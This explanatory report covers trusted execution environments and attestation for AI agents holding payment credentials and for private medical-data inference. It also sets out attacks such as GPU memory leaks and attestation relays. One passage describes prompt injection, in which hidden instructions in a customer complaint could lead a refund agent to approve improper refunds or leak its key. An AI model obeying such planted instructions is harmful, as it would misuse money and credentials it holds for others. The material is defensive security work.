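# Trusted Execution Environments for AI Agents with Production Credentials and Inference on Private Data

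## Agents with credentials, inference endpoints and trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose memory the host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators cannot read or alter. The hypervisor is the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, and in a public cloud the cloud company runs it. Chip makers developed TEEs for general purposes such as guarding encryption keys and processing regulated records. Companies now also give AI agents credentials for payment systems and databases, and send models data that patients or clients expect to stay private. TEEs can protect these credentials and data when the agents and models run on someone else's machines, as they often do.

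On an ordinary machine, the infrastructure operator can read whatever a program holds in memory. The operator is whoever controls the host machine, its hypervisor and its management systems, including an attacker who has taken them over. Confidential computing means running programs inside TEEs to prevent this. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market research firm IDC, in which 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it.

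### Agents, credentials and endpoints

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next action. Forough and colleagues adopt a definition in which the system carries out multi-step tasks by planning, calling outside tools, reading and writing a lasting memory and working with other agents, with little or no human intervention between steps. Ordinary code calls the model in a loop. The code sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model returns text that names a tool and its arguments. The code then runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again for the next step.

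Many tools require a credential, which is a key, token or password that lets its holder act on an outside system. A production credential gives access to the live system, where money moves and records change, rather than to a test copy. Many such systems accept any request with a valid key, whether it came from the agent, an employee or a thief. The harm a stolen key can do therefore depends on its permissions. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, a submission to the US standards agency on the security of agents, gives access to banking interfaces as an example of a tool that increases the potential harm. The consortium, an industry body at the Linux Foundation, also expects attackers to target the wallet and signing keys in agents' memory once agents start paying for services themselves.

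A retailer might run a refund agent on rented cloud servers. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and, if the retailer's rules allow it, tells the payment provider to return the money. To send that instruction, it holds a key issued by the payment provider. Someone who copies the key can send refund requests from another machine without going through the agent, and there the retailer's rules are not enforced.

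An inference endpoint is a network address at which a server accepts input for a trained model and returns the model's output. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. In the second example, a hospital sends patient notes to an inference endpoint on rented hardware and gets back a summary for the doctor on duty. This endpoint cannot change anything, and the data to protect are the notes, the summary, and the working state that the model builds up while it writes.

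The two cases have different hardware requirements. The refund agent's secret is a few dozen characters long and may stay valid for months. The hospital's secrets arrive in bulk all day and have to pass through a graphics processor (GPU), because large models run on GPUs.

### Data at rest, in transit and in use

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022) distinguishes three states of data: at rest in storage, in transit across a network, and in use in memory while a program processes it. Encryption is routine for the first two, and Microsoft describes its Azure cloud as already encrypting data in both. Data in use is harder to encrypt because an ordinary program cannot add up, search or summarise ciphertext. IBM's *What is confidential computing?* states that an application therefore needs its data unencrypted in memory, where a memory dump or a compromised administrator account can expose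 it.

A patient note passes through all three states in a few seconds. It is stored encrypted on the hospital's disk and travels to the endpoint over an encrypted connection. The server then decrypts it, splits it into tokens and copies them to the GPU. Anyone with access to the memory holding the note can read it from the time it is decrypted until that memory is overwritten.

Secrets vaults leave the same gap. A vault is a service that stores credentials in encrypted form, checks which program is requesting them and logs each release. It keeps keys out of source code and configuration files. But if the payment provider requires the key itself in each request, the vault has to give the refund agent the real key, and the agent's process then holds a readable copy. Encrypting that copy doesn't solve the problem, because the process then needs a second key to decrypt the first. The Confidential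 Computing Consortium describes the same problem with confidential models, where the software must decrypt the model before running it and so needs access to the decryption key, which is often stored in cleartext inside the application image.

A hardware security module is a dedicated device that stores keys and signs messages internally, without releasing the key. It works with systems that accept signatures but doesn't help when a provider requires the key itself. It is also unsuited to running a language model.

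Attackers have long known that data can be stolen while it is in use. The Confidential Computing Consortium cites the breach of the US retailer Target, in which malware scraped data from memory. In a cloud, data in use is exposed by design. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) note in *AMD SEV-SNP* that a conventional hypervisor can read and write all the memory and processor registers of every virtual machine it runs. Cloud companies respond with background checks, access audits and network segmentation, which govern people but leave the hypervisor's technical access unchanged.

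Cryptography can also keep data private during computation. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation directly on ciphertext, and secure multi-party computation splits a calculation among parties so that none of them sees the whole input. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of these methods at two to four orders of magnitude. An answer that normally takes one second would therefore take between 100 seconds and nearly three hours, which is too slow for interactive work with large models. Homomorphic encryption on its own also doesn't guarantee that the server performed the right computation.

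### The properties of a trusted execution environment

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a TEE as an environment that gives "a level of assurance" of three properties. A fourth property, attestability, matters whenever the user is remote from the machine.

- **Data confidentiality.** Unauthorised parties cannot view data in use inside the TEE. A memory dump of the host does not yield the refund agent's key.
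- **Data integrity.** They cannot add, remove or alter that data. An operator cannot turn a refund of 20 dollars into one of 2,000 by editing memory.
- **Code integrity.** They cannot add, remove or alter the code that runs there, for example by swapping the hospital's summariser for a version that keeps copies.
- **Attestability.** The TEE can supply evidence of its origin and current state, signed by the hardware, for a remote party to check.

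A TEE can exist without attestability, but confidential computing cannot. The consortium's 2022 analysis lists the property among features that a TEE may or may not have, next to code confidentiality (hiding the program as well as the data) and recoverability (a way back to a sound state after a compromise). The same analysis defines confidential computing as computation in a hardware-based, attested TEE, and the consortium's reply to the US standards agency calls attestability the only one of these extras that confidential computing strictly requires. Anybody renting a machine needs the attested kind. Bursell, in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a talk by the consortium's executive director, gives the reason: a customer who does not trust the person running the machine has no grounds to trust that person's word that the workload is inside a TEE. (A workload is the program,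 with its configuration and dependencies, that runs there.)

The consortium's definition requires hardware because a breach in one layer of a computer can undo the protections in every layer above it. For example, an operating system can isolate programs from each other, but the hypervisor underneath can read them all. The consortium therefore wants the protection in the lowest layer, the silicon, and excludes software-only designs.

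AMD's SEV-SNP is a typical example. According to Asad and colleagues, an encryption engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts a virtual machine's data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. Each virtual machine has its own key, which the hypervisor never receives. The hypervisor still schedules the virtual machine and handles its input and output, but it finds only ciphertext in memory. The data exists as plaintext only inside the processor package, because the processor needs plaintext to compute.

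The phrase "a level of assurance" is deliberately modest. The Confidential Computing Consortium states that there is no absolute security, and aims to make access through the host not "economically or logically viable" for an attacker. The assurance also excludes availability, so an operator who cannot read the refund agent's memory can still switch the agent off.

### The trusted computing base

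The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. Microsoft's *Trusted compute base* says that a compromise of any single component in the base may endanger the whole system, so a smaller base is safer. The base is large in an ordinary public cloud, where the Confidential Computing Consortium counts the hardware, the firmware of the processor and its peripherals, the host operating system, the hypervisor and the provider's orchestration system, which decides what runs where. Confidential computing aims to reduce the base to the hardware and the protected application.

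Asad and colleagues list what a user of SEV-SNP must still trust: AMD's manufacturing, its handling of root keys, its security processor's firmware, the service that distributes its certificates, the workload's own code, and the company that houses the machine. The workload's code is included because a TEE will run a program even if it has security holes. The hosting company must be trusted not to physically attack the running hardware. In most clouds, this company also operates the hypervisor, which the design treats as untrusted. Asad and colleagues conclude that SEV-SNP "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". That seems to describe processor-based TEEs generally, and it seems a good trade for most users, though it doesn't help a user who worries about the chip maker.

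### Four places to draw the boundary

TEE products differ mainly in how much they enclose. Every product in the table also depends on whoever houses the machine not tampering with the hardware, which the table does not list.

| Boundary | Products | What is inside | Whom the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process enclave | Intel SGX | Selected code and data of one application; the operating system and the rest of the application stay outside | Intel, and the author of the enclave code |
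| Confidential virtual machine | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine, with its operating system, libraries and applications | The chip maker and its firmware suppliers, and the authors of all software in the virtual machine |
| Cloud-provider enclave | AWS Nitro Enclaves | A small, separate virtual machine split off from the customer's own, with no disk or network connection | AWS, and the authors of the software in the enclave |
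| Confidential GPU | NVIDIA H100 and successors | GPU memory and computation, including the model, the prompts and the working state | NVIDIA, and everyone the accompanying confidential virtual machine requires |

A process enclave has the smallest trusted computing base of the four but takes the most programming work, because the programmer has to divide the application into trusted and untrusted parts. Forough and colleagues also mention its limited protected memory and the overhead of each crossing into and out of the enclave. They judge SGX well suited to sensitive components, such as the code that handles a credential, but awkward for a complete agent.

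A confidential virtual machine, by contrast, lets the retailer move in its refund agent with little or no rewriting. But all the software inside the virtual machine becomes part of the trusted computing base, and the hardware does little to isolate the components from one another, so a flaw in a logging library could expose the payment key.

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists AWS Nitro Enclaves alongside SGX and TDX as off-the-shelf solutions, but Nitro Enclaves require a different kind of trust. The customer has to trust AWS, which builds the hypervisor and hardware that enforce the isolation and also signs the attestation. Nitro Enclaves keep out the customer's own administrators and any intruder on the customer's main virtual machine. That may be enough for a retailer worried about its own staff or malware on its servers, but not for a hospital that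 has to exclude the cloud company itself.

GPUs need their own protection because the processor's TEE does not cover data sent to another chip. Forough and colleagues consider it impractical to run models with billions of parameters entirely within a processor's TEE. On the H100, the system encrypts data before sending it from the processor to the GPU, then places it in a protected region of the GPU's memory. The GPU cannot attest to the whole system alone, so it depends on a confidential virtual machine running under TDX or SEV-SNP. The hospital's endpoint therefore needs both the protected GPU and the virtual machine. The refund agent needs only the virtual machine if it calls a model hosted elsewhere, but the model's host then sees whatever the agent puts in its prompts. In either case, the protection does not extend to the payment provider's systems or any outside storage.

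### Hardware on offer in late 2026

Intel is phasing out SGX, its process enclave technology. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* dates the announcement to October 2026 and reports that Diamond Rapids will be the last server processor with SGX. Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s, but new development goes to TDX. Roach (2026), in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*, expects Diamond Rapids in 2027. Until then, Intel's newest server generations are Xeon 6 and Xeon 6+. A team could still build on SGX today, but it would be choosing a platform that Intel plans to stop supporting.

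TDX is becoming more common in ordinary cloud products. Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* (2026) announced general availability of TDX-protected nodes in Azure's managed service for Kubernetes, the system many companies use to run containers. Microsoft also demonstrated a way to extend the protected boundary from a Xeon 6 processor to a network device that has passed attestation.

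Several generations of AMD's EPYC server processors support SEV-SNP, but their protections differ. Asad and colleagues report that the first, Milan, encrypts memory with 128-bit keys, while Genoa and later parts use 256-bit keys. Researchers have also extracted the root attestation secret from first-generation parts. The fifth generation, Turin, now hosts Google's TPU 8tx. Gibson (2026), in *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*, reports that this is the first cloud system with Google's own AI chips to offer hardware-enforced confidential computing. Google chose Turin over its own Arm-based Axion processor, likely because its audited software for confidential computing runs only on x86, the Intel and AMD processor family (TechRadar, *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*). That would fit Forough and colleagues' assessment that the evidence for Arm CCA in agent systems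 still comes mainly from research prototypes.

NVIDIA's third generation of confidential computing is available in Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, the protection covers the CPUs, the GPUs and the links among them, with encryption on every bus, which matters for models too large for one GPU. Buck (2026), in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, announced on 1 December that AWS customers can now rent these systems. Renting the hardware does not necessarily mean that confidential mode is switched on, so a hospital would need the cloud company to confirm that it is.

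## Who can read a secret while it is in use

Whether a TEE is worth using depends on whom the retailer and the hospital have to keep out. Forough and colleagues sort attackers into four classes by what they control: only the inputs, a neighbouring workload, the infrastructure, or a fellow agent. Confidential computing is mainly designed to stop attackers who control the infrastructure, and it does much less against the other three classes.

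### The four adversaries

An external attacker controls no privileged software and can only send inputs and watch what is visible from outside. For the refund agent, this could be a customer whose complaint contains hidden instructions to the model (prompt injection). These instructions could lead the agent to approve a refund it should refuse or, if the model can see the agent's key, to paste the key into the reply. The hospital's endpoint has no tools, so a malicious sentence in a referral letter can distort the summary but cannot make the model send the notes elsewhere. A TEE stops neither attack, because it runs the workload as written on whatever input arrives. It also does not help if an outsider exploits a bug in the agent's server software and reads the key from inside the TEE.

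A compromised co-tenant controls another workload on the same hardware but not the hypervisor, so it cannot read the refund agent's memory directly. It can try to infer the key from cache timing or contention for the memory bus, and it can look for pieces of patient notes left on a shared GPU. A TEE partly stops this adversary. Forough and colleagues credit it with stronger isolation than an ordinary virtual machine, but not with strong resistance to side channels, which are leaks through timing and other traces of shared hardware.

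On an ordinary machine, the infrastructure operator can copy the refund key, read every patient note and change the amount of a refund. A TEE prevents all three as long as the hardware behaves as specified, but physical and firmware attacks have broken that assumption on some products. The operator can still see metadata, such as when the refund agent contacts the payment provider, or when and how much data the hospital sends. Unless the designers add a defence, the operator can also restart a workload from an old snapshot. A refund agent restored to its state from an hour ago might pay the same refund twice.

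The fourth adversary is a compromised agent that works alongside the protected one. Suppose the retailer adds a second agent that screens complaints for fraud. An attacker who controls it can send false clearances, replay old ones, or write false entries into any shared memory. The hospital's endpoint faces this adversary only if another agent handles its traffic. For example, an agent that collects notes for the endpoint could insert false ones or send the finished summaries to someone else. A TEE helps partly. Attestation can show that a message came from a known agent running approved code, but that code may be passing on an injected instruction. Forough and colleagues add that no standard mechanism proves that the last action in a chain of agents stayed within what the user authorised. They present the four classes in increasing order of strength, though a compromised agent can usually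 read far less memory than the operator can.

### Where the plaintext sits

A secret in use usually exists in several copies, and a TEE covers only some of them.

| Location | What it may hold | What a TEE changes |
|---|---|---|
| Process memory | Keys, access tokens, decrypted notes | Hides them from the host, but not from other code inside the boundary |
| Prompts and conversation history | Complaints, notes, tool results, sometimes keys | Hides them where the agent runs; the model's host needs its own TEE |
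| Attention cache | The model's working state for the whole conversation | Hides it only if the GPU is inside the boundary |
| Other GPU memory | Model weights and intermediate results | Hides them only if the GPU is inside the boundary |
| Logs | Prompts, tool arguments, whole requests with their keys | Nothing, once the workload writes them outside |
| Crash dumps | A copy of memory at the moment of failure | Depends on which system writes the dump |
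| Snapshots | A virtual machine's disk, and often its memory | Hides the memory; the disk needs separate encryption |
| Long-term memory stores | Months of past interactions | Nothing, if the store runs outside the boundary |

The attention cache (often called the KV cache) holds intermediate results for each token the model has read, so that the model does not have to recompute them for every new token. It grows with the conversation. Forough and colleagues consider it as sensitive as the text itself, because someone who copies it may be able to reconstruct the conversation. Even after the hospital deletes a note from the server's main memory, the note may therefore be recoverable while the GPU still holds the cache.

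Logs are a common gap in this protection because the workload writes them itself. If a developer turns on debug logging for outgoing requests, the refund agent may write its payment key to a log file, and the hardware cannot distinguish this from legitimate output. Tracing tools that record an agent's prompts and tool calls create the same problem.

A host that dumps the memory of a confidential virtual machine gets ciphertext. But if the operating system inside the virtual machine crashes and saves its own dump, that dump contains plaintext, and anyone who can read the disk or the crash-reporting service can search it for keys. A team can avoid this by turning those dumps off or encrypting them with a key that the host does not hold.

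An administrator can also back up a running virtual machine by taking a snapshot, and a thief with the same access can take the copy and search it later. According to Google Cloud, an attacker who controls the management server of VMware, a widely used virtualisation product, can reach the storage underneath every application, bypassing the permissions that the guest operating systems enforce. Memory encryption doesn't protect that storage.

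### LeftoverLocals and other leaks between tenants

The best-known leak of language model data between GPU users is LeftoverLocals, which the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024. Later summaries describe it inconsistently. Forough and colleagues, for example, call it a leak of the attention cache that lets an attacker reconstruct full conversations, but the original disclosure describes a leak from somewhere other than the attention cache.

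The data leaked from local memory, a small, fast scratch area inside each of a GPU's compute units. The AMD card in the demonstration had 84 units with 64 kilobytes each, about 5 megabytes in all. Affected GPUs did not clear this area between programs. An attacker who could run ordinary GPU code on the same machine could read what the previous program had left, using fewer than ten lines of code and usually without special privileges.

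Trail of Bits used the flaw to listen to another user's chat with a model of seven billion parameters. The attack had two steps:

1. The attacker collected about 80 megabytes of weights while the model ran. This was only a fraction of the model, but enough to recognise which openly available model it was and download a full copy.
2. The attacker then watched for the input to the model's last layer, a list of numbers of about 4 kilobytes that fitted entirely in local memory. Multiplying it by the last layer's weights, taken from the downloaded copy, gave the next piece of the response.

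The attacker repeated the second step for each token. The recovered text had some duplicated, missing and wrong words but was easy to follow. The attack leaked pieces of weights and layer inputs, and in the demonstration the attacker reconstructed the model's responses. For the hospital, those responses would have been the summaries, which are almost as sensitive as the notes.

The demonstration was somewhat easier than a real attack because the researchers replaced one routine in llama.cpp, the program that ran the model, with their own version. The original routine stored its intermediate results in a less convenient form. The researchers say their version is closer to normal GPU practice and that a more complex method would work without the change.

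Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on hardware from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google found it on some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA confirmed that its devices were not affected, possibly because earlier research into leaks on its GPUs had alerted it to the problem. Large clouds were probably not exposed, since they rarely let customers share a GPU without physically dividing it, though Trail of Bits had no conclusive evidence about this. A hospital that ran its model on a shared server with an affected AMD card might have been exposed.

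When the leak was disclosed, Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with an M2 still leaked. Qualcomm had patched some devices, and Imagination had released a fix the month before. AMD began offering mitigations in May 2024. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, a new operating mode stops processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers between them. Because this mode can slow the GPU down, it is off until an administrator turns it on. For one data-centre GPU, the MI210, the update that protects virtual machines from each other is dated June 2025. A TEE on the CPU alone would not have prevented the leak, and the simplest defence is to avoid sharing a GPU with strangers.

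Co-tenants can also attack through the processor. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, tested this on Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS, using ordinary rented virtual machines to attack others that the researchers had also rented. The attack used a flaw in older Intel processors, known since 2018, that lets a virtual machine read data from a core's innermost cache. Clouds normally keep other customers' data out of that cache, but the researchers made the hypervisor load the victim's data there. On Google Cloud they extracted a web server's private encryption key in 15 hours on average. On AWS they got no customer data, because its hypervisor does not map guests' sensitive memory into its own address space. Both companies have since deployed a patch. Memory encryption would not by itself stop this kind of leak, because it does not cover the processor's cache.

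A customer who trusts the cloud company's staff may still have to worry about other customers, because a co-tenant can sometimes gain the operator's level of access. The Hacker News (2026) reports on GPUBreach, an attack that starts from an unprivileged process on a GPU. It uses Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, to gain control of the GPU's memory. It then exploits bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take over the whole host. The researchers demonstrated it on GDDR6 memory. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that a later attack of this type produced no bit flips on HBM, the memory in most large data-centre GPUs. The hospital's large model is therefore less exposed than a small one on a workstation card.

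### How likely is a hostile or compromised operator?

Most intrusions start with something other than reading a secret in use. Verizon's 2026 breach report drew on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. It covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Attackers first got in by exploiting software vulnerabilities in 31% of cases and by abusing credentials in 13%, according to Security Point Break (2026). The credential figure fell from the year before, partly because Verizon changed how it counts.

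Cloud compromises have a different mix of causes, but one no more favourable to TEEs. SecurityWeek reports figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, for the cloud compromises it investigated. Voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones an employee and talks them into giving access, accounted for 23%. Third-party compromise made up 17%, stolen credentials 16%, email phishing 15%, insiders 14% and software exploits 6%. A TEE does little about phishing and stolen credentials, which together account for 54%, because the thief ends up with a valid login. It does nothing about a payment key that a developer has published in a code repository by mistake. The insider figure does not separate a cloud company's staff from the victim's own, so it is unclear how far it supports the case for TEEs.

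Documented insider cases at hosting companies mostly involve harm other than reading secrets in use. The Justice Department's May 2026 announcement, *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, describes twin brothers at a company that hosted data for US government agencies. One brother used a database query to look up a person's plaintext password, which was later used to enter that person's email account. After the company fired both men in February 2025, they deleted about 96 databases. Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025) names the company as Opexus and reports that both had earlier convictions for hacking the State Department. IBTimes UK's *Dutch web host Verelox suffers huge outage* reports an older case in which the company lost most of its servers when a former administrator allegedly wiped them.

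A TEE would have made little difference in either case. The password query used ordinary staff access to a database, and TEEs do not protect against deletion. These incidents show that people with privileged access at hosting companies sometimes abuse it, but neither is an example of someone reading a customer's memory from the host.

The attacks closest to the threat that TEEs address come from state-sponsored hackers. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (CISA, NSA and Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2025) describes malware that Chinese state-sponsored actors use on VMware management servers. From there, they can steal copies of virtual machine snapshots, extract credentials from them, and create hidden virtual machines. In the one case that the report describes in detail, the malware gave the intruders access from April 2024 until at least September 2025.

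That case also shows why statistics about entry routes understate the operator threat. The intruders began on a web server, used service account credentials to reach other machines, and copied a directory of accounts. The directory gave them the login of an outside IT provider, which they used to enter the management server. Survey researchers would probably classify this under web servers or stolen credentials, even though the intruders gained an operator's powers. A TEE could have kept the memory in any stolen snapshots unreadable. The intruders also exported cryptographic keys from a sign-on server, and if they did so by breaking into that server's own operating system, a TEE would not have protected the keys.

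Theft through the host may also be harder to notice than other theft. Hertogh and colleagues report that neither Google's nor Amazon's monitoring detected their attacks. The lack of public cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ransomware, where attackers tell their victims in order to demand payment. But it is still some evidence, and none of the incidents above involves staff at a large public cloud reading a customer's memory.

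The argument from breach statistics seems stronger for a refund agent on a large public cloud. The retailer would probably gain more at first from patching its software, protecting staff logins and limiting what the payment key can do than from a TEE, which would guard against a rarer event. A TEE matters more if the retailer runs the agent on its own VMware cluster or with a small hosting company. A few administrator accounts may then control every virtual machine, and an attacker could gain access to them with a single successful phone call. The BRICKSTORM report describes a private installation of this kind, where a TEE protects against an attack that governments have documented.

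The hospital has a stronger case for a TEE, even on a well-run cloud. It sends notes all day to machines it does not control, and it cannot replace a leaked diagnosis the way the retailer can replace a leaked key. An endpoint that serves many hospitals is also a more attractive target than any one of them, and its operator may want to show customers that its staff cannot read their notes. Organisations that expect foreign intelligence services to target them also have reason to use a TEE, because those attackers are patient enough to work their way to the management server.

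## Attestation: how a machine proves what it is running

Attestation lets the hospital check, before it sends any notes, that the cloud company is running the approved summariser inside a real TEE. The processor signs a report of the code it has loaded, and a remote party compares that report with what the hospital has approved.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, usually cited as RFC 9334, provides a common vocabulary for this exchange. It is an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and it does not prescribe a protocol.

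The attester is the machine that produces the report, such as the confidential virtual machine running the refund agent. The verifier checks the report's signature, freshness and contents, then issues a signed result. The relying party acts on that result. The retailer's relying party is the key service that holds the payment key. The hospital is its own relying party, because it decides whether to send the notes. The chip maker gives the verifier certificates for its hardware, and the workload's publisher provides the reference value, which is the measurement an approved workload should produce.

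The result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the attester sends its report to the verifier, gets back a signed result and presents it wherever it needs access. In the background-check model, the attester gives the report to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. The passport model saves time when a workload needs secrets from several services, but the attester can store and reuse the result, so the relying party has to check how old it is.

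*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, gives a passport example using a model that estimates diabetes risk. The model is stored encrypted in a TDX virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The workload gets a report from the processor and sends it to Intel's verifier, rather than Microsoft, to be checked. The verifier returns a signed token, which the workload presents to a key service to get the decryption key.

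### Measured boot

A cryptographic hash function, written H, turns any input into a short value of fixed length. Changing one byte of the input changes the value, and nobody can feasibly find a second input that gives the same one. A workload has many components, so the machine combines their hashes into a single measurement, one component at a time:

new value = H(old value || H(component))

The symbol || means joining two strings end to end, and the first "old value" is a string of zeros. Each stage of the boot process measures the next one before starting it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel. Because of this order, a malicious kernel cannot act until its own hash is in the chain. It can then add further values but cannot remove that hash. To restore the expected value,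 it would have to find a component whose hash brings the chain back to it, which is infeasible.

On SEV-SNP, a separate security processor on the AMD chip computes the chain as the hypervisor loads the virtual machine's first pages of memory. According to Asad and colleagues, each step includes the page's contents, address, type and access permissions. Loading the same code at a different address or in a different order therefore gives a different measurement.

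### The signed report and the certificate chain

A running workload can request a report from the processor at any time. On SEV-SNP the report is about one kilobyte long, and four of its fields matter most here. The measurement identifies the code. The firmware version shows whether the platform has the fixes for known flaws, and the newest report format also lists which mitigations are active. The debug flag shows whether the host can inspect the virtual machine. On TDX, for example, debug mode gives the hypervisor access to the processor state and private memory, so a report can have the expected measurement even though the workload has no confidentiality. The fourth field holds 64 bytes chosen by the workload. The processor's signature covers all four fields.

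The verifier must then check that a real chip produced the signature. AMD uses a chain of three keys. The root key signs a certificate for a processor family's key, the family key signs a certificate for each chip's key, and the chip's key signs the report. The chip derives its key from secrets that AMD fused into the silicon and from the firmware version. Updating the firmware therefore changes the key, and a chip running an older version should not be able to compute the key for a newer one.

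The verifier should keep its own copy of AMD's root certificate. If it downloads the root each time, an attacker on the network could substitute a fake root and a chain of fake certificates beneath it. The verifier must also check AMD's list of revoked certificates, because the signature on a chip's certificate can still verify after AMD has revoked it.

A valid chain shows that the chip is genuine, but not where it is. An attacker with a genuine AMD server at home can also produce valid reports, which matters because physical attacks require possession of the machine. Birkholz and colleagues therefore suggest that a verifier may want to trust only specific devices rather than every device from a manufacturer. AMD's reports can identify the individual chip, but some cloud companies use an alternative signing key that hides the chip's identity.

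### The nonce and the public key

If the verifier checked only the signature, measurement, firmware version and debug flag, a dishonest operator could save a report while a machine ran the approved code, restart the machine with altered code, and send the saved report whenever anyone asked. To prevent this replay, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and requires the report to include it. A timestamp would be less reliable because many TEEs lack their own clock and would have to rely on the host's.

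A nonce alone does not stop a relay attack, in which the operator runs the approved agent on one machine and a key-stealing program on another. The program receives the verifier's nonce, passes it to the approved agent and gets back a fresh, valid report. It forwards this report along with its own public key, and the key service encrypts the payment key with that public key, so the program can decrypt it.

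The defence is to put the public key into the report as well. The workload creates a key pair inside the TEE, where the private half stays, and fills the 64-byte field with

D = H(nonce || public key)

The verifier has the nonce it sent and the public key used on the connection, so it can compute D itself and compare the result with the value in the report. A match shows that the processor signed the report after the nonce was created and that the encrypted channel ends inside the attested workload. Asad and colleagues describe the nonce and the key hash as separate uses of the field, but a workload that needs both can join them and hash the result. The nonce should have a fixed length so that the joined string can be split in only one way.

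The processor measures the virtual machine at launch, and a new report repeats that measurement under a new signature. A newly signed report may therefore contain a measurement that is months old.

### A worked verification

Suppose the retailer's key service checks the refund agent before releasing the payment key. The hashes below are made up and have four digits, while real hashes on SEV-SNP have 96 hexadecimal digits.

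The firmware hashes to 7c21, the kernel to 15d0 and the agent's program image to e862. The chain runs as follows:

1. H(0000 || 7c21) = a4e9
2. H(a4e9 || 15d0) = 5b37
3. H(5b37 || e862) = c91f

The retailer computed c91f in advance and gave it to the verifier as the reference value. The verifier sends the nonce 8d42. The agent's public key is 61b5, so the agent places H(8d42 || 61b5) = 2ea7 in the report.

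One dishonest way to get the key is to replace the agent with a version that writes its payment key to a log. The new image hashes to 09bb, so the last step of the chain becomes H(5b37 || 09bb) = 77d4. Another way is for the operator to relay a report from the approved agent but present the operator's own public key, f30c. The verifier then checks the report for H(8d42 || f30c) = b618. The table uses the same nonce throughout for simplicity.

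| Check | Approved agent | Altered agent | Relayed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature leads to the chip maker's root | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Measurement is c91f | c91f, pass | 77d4, **fail** | c91f, pass |
| Firmware version is at least 11 | 12, pass | 12, pass | 12, pass |
| Debug is off | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Caller-supplied data matches the nonce and the connection's key | 2ea7, pass | 2ea7, pass | 2ea7 instead of b618, **fail** |
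| Decision | Release the key | Refuse | Refuse |

The signature is valid in all three columns, so a verifier that checked only the signature would give the payment key to the altered agent and to the thief.

### Combining CPU and GPU reports

The hospital has to check the GPU as well, because its notes end up in GPU memory. NVIDIA's GPUs produce their own signed reports. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2025 security analysis of NVIDIA's design, describes a chain of five certificates from NVIDIA's root to the key that signs the report, which contains measurements and identifies the versions of the GPU's firmware and driver. If the measurements match the expected ones, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state. On current Blackwell GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote party checks this report together with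 a TDX report on the virtual machine.

Valid reports from the processor and the GPU do not prove that the two are working together. The operator could connect the hospital's virtual machine to an unprotected GPU and supply a report from a protected one elsewhere. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes attackers "borrowing" a GPU report this way, which works because NVIDIA's reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine. Sending the same nonce to both chips would not prevent this, because it shows only that both reports are recent.

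Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, present a system called Omega that makes the CPU report cover the GPU report. Omega runs agents on AMD SEV-SNP processors with NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and its platform attestation works in five steps:

1. When the virtual machine starts, Omega's software checks the GPU's report and sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU.
2. The user sends a nonce.
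3. Omega creates a key pair for a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method by which two parties derive a shared secret from each other's public keys. It then requests a CPU report, supplying the nonce, a hash of the GPU report and a hash of its public key.
4. Omega sends the user the CPU report, the GPU report, the public key and the measurements of the software loaded during boot.
5. The user verifies everything, including that the GPU report hashes to the value in the CPU report, and completes the key exchange. The resulting secret encrypts all later requests.

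If the operator swaps in another GPU report, its hash won't match the one in the CPU report, which the operator cannot change without invalidating AMD's signature. But the processor signs whatever hash the software in the virtual machine supplies, without examining the GPU. The link between the two reports is therefore reliable only if that software has checked that the GPU on its encrypted channel is the one in the GPU report, which is one reason to measure the software. An attacker who could forge the CPU report could also fake the link.

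Other systems combine the reports differently. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network of rented machines that ties the GPU report to the TDX report through the same caller-supplied field, and repeats the check about every 72 minutes. Intel (2026) offers a service that collects the CPU and GPU reports separately. Intel checks the CPU report, NVIDIA checks the GPU report, and the customer receives one token with both results. The token doesn't by itself show that both results describe the same machine.

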